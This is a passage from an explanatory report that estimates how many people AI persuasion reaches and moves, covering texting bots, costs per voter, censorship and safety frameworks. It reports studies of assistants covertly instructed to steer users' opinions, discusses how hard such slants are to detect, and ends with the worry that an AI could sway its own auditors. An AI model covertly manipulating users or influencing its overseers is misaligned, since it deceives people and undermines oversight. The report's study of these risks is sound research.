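The formula counts both honest argument and deceit. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Most experiments record only how far opinions moved.

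The number of people a bot moves is its reach multiplied by its effect, so the smaller factor has more room to increase the total. With a reach of 1.7% and an effect of 21 points, converting everyone who replied would move about five times as many people, while getting everyone to reply would move 59 times as many if the effect stayed the same.

### The factors AI changes

In the political scientist John Zaller's two-step model of persuasion, a voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies that model to chatbots and estimates the cost of both steps. The table combines some of its figures with results from other trials.

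| Factor | Older means | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the argument | about £7 (14 minutes of a debater's time at £30 an hour) | about $0.05 per conversation |
| Effect on people who receive it | 13.5 points (campaign video) | 20.3 points |
| Share of the effect left after five weeks | 56% (three-minute video) | 57% |
| Share of contacted people who engage | 27.9% (canvassers in New Haven, 1998) | 0.9% to 1.7% (texting bots, 2026) |

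The table is a guide to direction only, because its rows come from different studies and the last one compares a knock on the door with a text message. AI has made arguments almost free to produce and more persuasive. The older Claude models in the 2025 cost study were only as persuasive as campaign videos, while the models that Chen and colleagues tested that August were 50% more persuasive than a video. The share of the effect that lasts has not changed much, and AI has done little to get people to engage.

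When arguments take little effort to produce, an actor can also contact more people and publish more. DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and that a former editor at the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used it to mass-produce articles. DiResta concludes that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains an open question.

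More messages can also reduce the share that people read. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democrats with digital campaigning, says political texting worked until campaigns overused it. She doubts AI can fix a channel people already hate.

### A bot that texts a million voters

If a campaign's bot texts a million voters and 1.7% reply, as in the campaign Tadepalli describes, it has 17,000 conversations. If these shift opinion by 21 points, as an open conversation about basic income did, the campaign moves 3,570 people, or about 0.36% of those it texted.

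The 21-point effect comes from a survey taken minutes after the conversation. In the cost study, a chatbot raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. With a 5-point effect, the texting campaign would move 850 people. At the Wisconsin group's lower reply rate, 1.1 million texts would have moved about 2,100 people with a 21-point effect and 500 with a 5-point effect.

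Even the lower figures may be too high. They are calculated as if everyone who replied had a full conversation, though some presumably wrote back only to ask the sender to stop. They also depend on the assumption that a voter interrupted by a text responds like someone paid to chat.

### An assistant with ten million users

A company that secretly instructs its own assistant already has an audience. Velez and colleagues estimated that eight weeks of covert arguments shifted a yes-or-no vote on basic income by 1 percentage point. For ten million users that is 100,000 people, about 28 times as many as the texting bot moves at its best. The 1 point is an average over everyone who had the covert assistant, including the 40% who never encountered the topic, so it already accounts for reach.

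The interval around that point runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the result for ten million users could range from 160,000 people moving away from the intended view to 370,000 moving toward it. A negative effect is possible because some users may react against an assistant they suspect of pushing a view.

The ten million also have to be people who don't already agree with the company. In the experiment, the assistant argued against whatever each person already thought, whereas a company promoting a cause would want everyone to hold the same view. If a third of its users already held that view, it would need 15 million users to have ten million left to persuade.

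The direction of the argument may matter too. The covert effect was 0.057 standard deviations among opponents of basic income and 0.022 among supporters, although Velez's team made this comparison after seeing the data. The assistant could introduce a case for the policy more easily than a case against it. People assigned the favourable argument had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income, compared with 1.8 for those assigned the unfavourable one.

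### What $10 million buys

Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $100 with video ads and $48 to $75 with a chatbot. At those prices, $10 million would persuade about 100,000 voters with ads or 133,000 to 208,000 with chatbots.

The $100 figure takes three steps:

1. A video of a teacher arguing for the lower college fees raised support by about 13 points at once and about 5 points five weeks later, the same as the chatbot. The researchers used the 5.
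2. People in the experiment had to watch the video, so the effect in ordinary life would be smaller. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much smaller. The median answer was that an unskippable YouTube ad keeps 14% of its survey effect, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues chose the 1%, which leaves 0.05 points, or one voter in 2,000.
3. Campaign professionals said that such ads cost about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election, or 5 cents each. Showing an ad to 2,000 people therefore costs $100.

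For chatbots, the researchers recruited people in three paid ways and counted the conversations. They then divided the cost per conversation by the same 5 points, with no discount.

| How they found people | Spending | Conversations | Cost of one conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram ads | $199.74 | 55 | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $264.35 | 102 | $2.64 | $53 |
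| Prolific, a paid survey panel | – | – | $2.39 | $48 |

The table gives the draft's figures, and the published article raises the top of the range to $75. Running the model costs about 5 cents per conversation, and the rest of the money goes toward getting people to talk to it. A free model would therefore save a campaign about $1 per persuaded voter.

The comparison depends heavily on the discount in step two. Chen and colleagues assume that a chatbot keeps all of its survey effect outside the survey, while an ad keeps only a hundredth. They say this probably favors the chatbot, and they found that people recruited through ads engaged less with it than the survey panel did. If ads instead keep 14% of their survey effect, the experts' median, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and $10 million would persuade 1.4 million people. Ads are cheaper than chatbots if they keep more than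 about 2%.

The harsh discount may be nearer the truth, because the field estimate of 6 votes per $1,000 of television advertising works out to about $167 a vote, much closer to $100 than to $7. No similar field estimate exists for chatbots, so nobody can check whether they need a separate discount.

The $10 million case also assumes that enough people can be recruited. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would yield 5,500 votes for about $260,000. On Facebook and Instagram, 8,253 people saw the ad with the reward, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the bot. Chen and colleagues calculate that if half of all American adults saw the ad and responded at the same rate, it would produce 57,000 votes, which would cost about $4.2 million at the study's prices. They think 57,000 may be an upper limit, because a university placed the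 ads and people respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors.

Video ads also reach a limited number of people. YouTube's planning tool estimated that a month of unskippable ads would reach 42 million people, which would mean 21,000 votes for $2.1 million. A buyer therefore couldn't spend $10 million in a month at the study's prices, so the figures of 133,000 to 208,000 are best read as a ratio of prices.

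Better models have probably lowered the chatbot's price since then. If the newer models' lead over a video (20.3 points against 13.5) also held five weeks later, the cost would fall to between $32 and $50 per person, and the same $10 million would persuade 200,000 to 313,000 people. Nobody has measured whether the lead lasts that long.

The cost of persuading one voter, measured when no opponent is responding, cannot be scaled up to a whole campaign. American campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political ads in the 2024 election cycle, according to AEI, a think tank in Washington. At $100 per persuaded voter, that would have persuaded 19 million people, about one in eight of those who voted. But much of the money went to fundraising, and much of the rest bought ads for opposing sides.

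### Powers the estimate leaves out

Some of the most serious worries about AI concern actors who do not need to pay for conversations. King's College London has published a prediction that AI will soon have unprecedented influence over human beliefs by producing huge volumes of factual-sounding claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found that volume mattered in the contests with expert debaters, but every participant had agreed to read what the AI wrote.

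**Control of an assistant.** The 1-point estimate comes from an assistant that raised the subject itself. A hidden slant worked about five times better when it shaped the answer to a question people had asked. A company could also wait for the days when users ask most about a subject, such as Election Day, when the share of Claude conversations about elections was about ten times the September figure.

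People use the same assistant for years, and Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. The effect of the covert arguments for or against basic income showed no sign of growing over eight weeks, but each person heard only about two. People who had trusted the assistant beforehand moved 0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD for people who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38).

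A bot that messaged a million voters and got 10% of them to reply, the highest reply rate any seller claims, would shift 5,000 people if its effect on those who replied were 5 percentage points and 21,000 if it were 21 points. The known reply rates all come from unsolicited texts, so they are a poor guide to how many people would reply to an agent that befriends them over several weeks before it mentions politics.

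**Cheaper censorship.** The formula counts only people who receive a message, so it leaves out those whom censorship keeps from receiving one. Chinese sites have needed human censors because keyword filters are bad at judging what a post is about. Language models are much better at this, so they could take over most of the work and delete posts in seconds, before anyone had read them. This would save wages and might reduce how much gets past the censors. How much it would change beliefs is unknown, because the studies of deleted posts did not count readers.

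**False majorities.** Forged comments can influence people without engaging them in conversation, because they appear under posts that people are already reading. They change what readers think others believe far more than what readers believe themselves, so an estimate that counts only people who changed their own minds would miss most of the effect. But the comments still have to be read, and most of the posts that OpenAI found in the Chinese tariff campaign had few or no readers.

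**Agenda-setting.** A campaign can change what people talk about without changing their beliefs. Each invented story about Zelenskyy's purchases did this for only about a week, so an operator would need a steady supply of new ones, which AI makes cheaper to produce.

Low prices may also matter most in small elections. *Tailored Truths* (2025) points out that they put mass persuasion within reach of small political groups and commercial interests, and that turnout in local council elections is only about 15%. In a town with 40,000 voters, that means 6,000 ballots. Overturning a 100-vote margin would require 51 people to switch, which would cost $2,400 to $3,800 at the prices above. But if the town responded to ads as people did in the cost study, only about 350 voters would talk to the bot and about 18 would change their minds. At 15% turnout, about three of those would vote. People willing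 to discuss a council election with a bot probably vote more often than that, but the group would still be limited by how few people it could reach and persuade, not by money.

### Forces that shrink the total

The worked cases set *u* at zero, which assumes that nobody counters the campaign. A correction undid the effect of Costello's conspiracy chatbot, and opposing clips cancelled each other out in the Chinese consultation experiment. Both studies delivered the reply to every participant, but real opponents can't reach everyone. A campaign facing a rival with an equally good bot would still lose much of its 3,570 people.

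Opinions also drift back, though how fast depends on the measure. In the cost study, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks on a five-point scale averaged over three questions, while 38% remained on the yes-or-no version of one question. The yes-or-no measure is more relevant to a campaign that needs votes.

Distrust is the force with the best direct measurement. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand had 3,208 Americans discuss housing policy or one of 15 other political questions with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that language models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by 48% (37% to 60%) and did not measurably reduce general trust in AI. Also telling people which way the chatbot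 would argue did not reduce the change further. DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that persuasion fell by 28% when people read that the model was biased against their party.

If a warning cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by 48%, the cost per persuaded voter would rise from $48–75 to $92–144, roughly what ads cost. This estimate assumes that someone other than the campaign shows the warning, and that the warning still works on people who have seen it many times.

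According to NPR, disclosure laws in North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell voters in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. In the cost study by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot told some participants it was human and others it was an AI, and it was equally persuasive in both cases.

Decay and distrust together reduce the effect more than either does alone. Of the 3,570 people the texting bot moves at first, about 1,370 would remain if the effect faded as it did in the cost study, and about 710 if the voters had also read the warning.

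Detection is mainly a risk for a company that steers its own users. Velez and colleagues replayed 437 opening messages from the covert conversations to an assistant that argued openly. A program trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 SD higher than the open ones. A company that argued harder would therefore give its customers worse answers and leave more evidence.

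Outsiders can collect that evidence on a large scale. Fortune (2025) describes a study, led by Sarah Cen, of 16 million chatbot responses about the 2024 American election. It found that the traits chatbots associated with each candidate shifted over time, possibly in response to the news. Joe Biden's scores fell for almost every adjective except "incompetent" after Kamala Harris replaced him as the Democratic candidate. An auditor would have to distinguish such ordinary drift from the effect of a hidden instruction, which is easy if the instruction produces a crude slant and much harder if the slant follows the news.

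### Competing for attention and controlling it

All of these forces are weaker against an actor that decides what people can see. It does not have to win their attention, because the censored version is the default, and opponents cannot easily reply to a missing message. The effect also does not have to last, since the actor can renew it every day.

In the Russian broadcasting study, the pro-government party's vote was 8.9 percentage points lower where people could receive the independent channel NTV. The government lost about 89,000 votes per million cast by leaving that channel on the air, roughly 25 times what a texting bot gains from a million voters at its best. The figure comes from one election and a new party, and it measures the effect of what people could watch over a whole campaign, whereas the bot had one conversation. Even allowing for these differences, the two kinds of power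 are not similar in size.

Control does not have to be complete, as the Beijing simulation showed. The same low curiosity that defeats a texting bot protects a censor.

AI therefore gives a campaign competing for attention better arguments at a lower price, which multiplies its total effect by perhaps 1.3 to 3 on the assumptions that favour chatbots most. A government that already controls its media had most of its capacity before AI, so AI mainly saves it money on staff. That saving may matter more to governments that could not previously afford to run such a system, or to provincial authorities like those in Henan, which built a crude firewall of their own.

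A company with a popular assistant falls between the two. It decides what its users read in one app, but they can check elsewhere or leave, and the measured effect of its covert steering is small. It would be closer to the censor's position if people stopped checking elsewhere. Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion has failed in the real world, but excludes the case of an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. The low reply rates behind that argument don't apply there, because the platform already has the audience.

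### Safety frameworks and the EU code

AI companies have disagreed about whether to test models for persuasion risks before release. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks and weapons, and the company rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for persuasion. Chen and colleagues objected that this rating rested mainly on how persuasive people judged the model's messages to be. Such judgements rarely correlate with how much a message changes opinions. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025 and said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

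Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the framework's threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Anthropic left persuasion out of its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood.

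The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and cyberattacks. On manipulation, the code covers models that could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, particularly over several exchanges and without people noticing. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the underlying duties in the Act from August 2026.

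For large populations, testing a model's persuasiveness measures only *e*. Velez and colleagues recommend that evaluations also measure how often persuasive content reaches users in ordinary use. Developers are well placed to do this because they have the conversation logs.

An estimate that counts how many people are persuaded gives little weight to a single official or engineer, even one who makes high-stakes decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with its own aims could try to sway the people who audit it. Low reach limits influence campaigns, but it would not protect auditors, because they have to read what the system writes. The trials with members of the public are also a poor guide to how an expert who expects to be deceived would respond.
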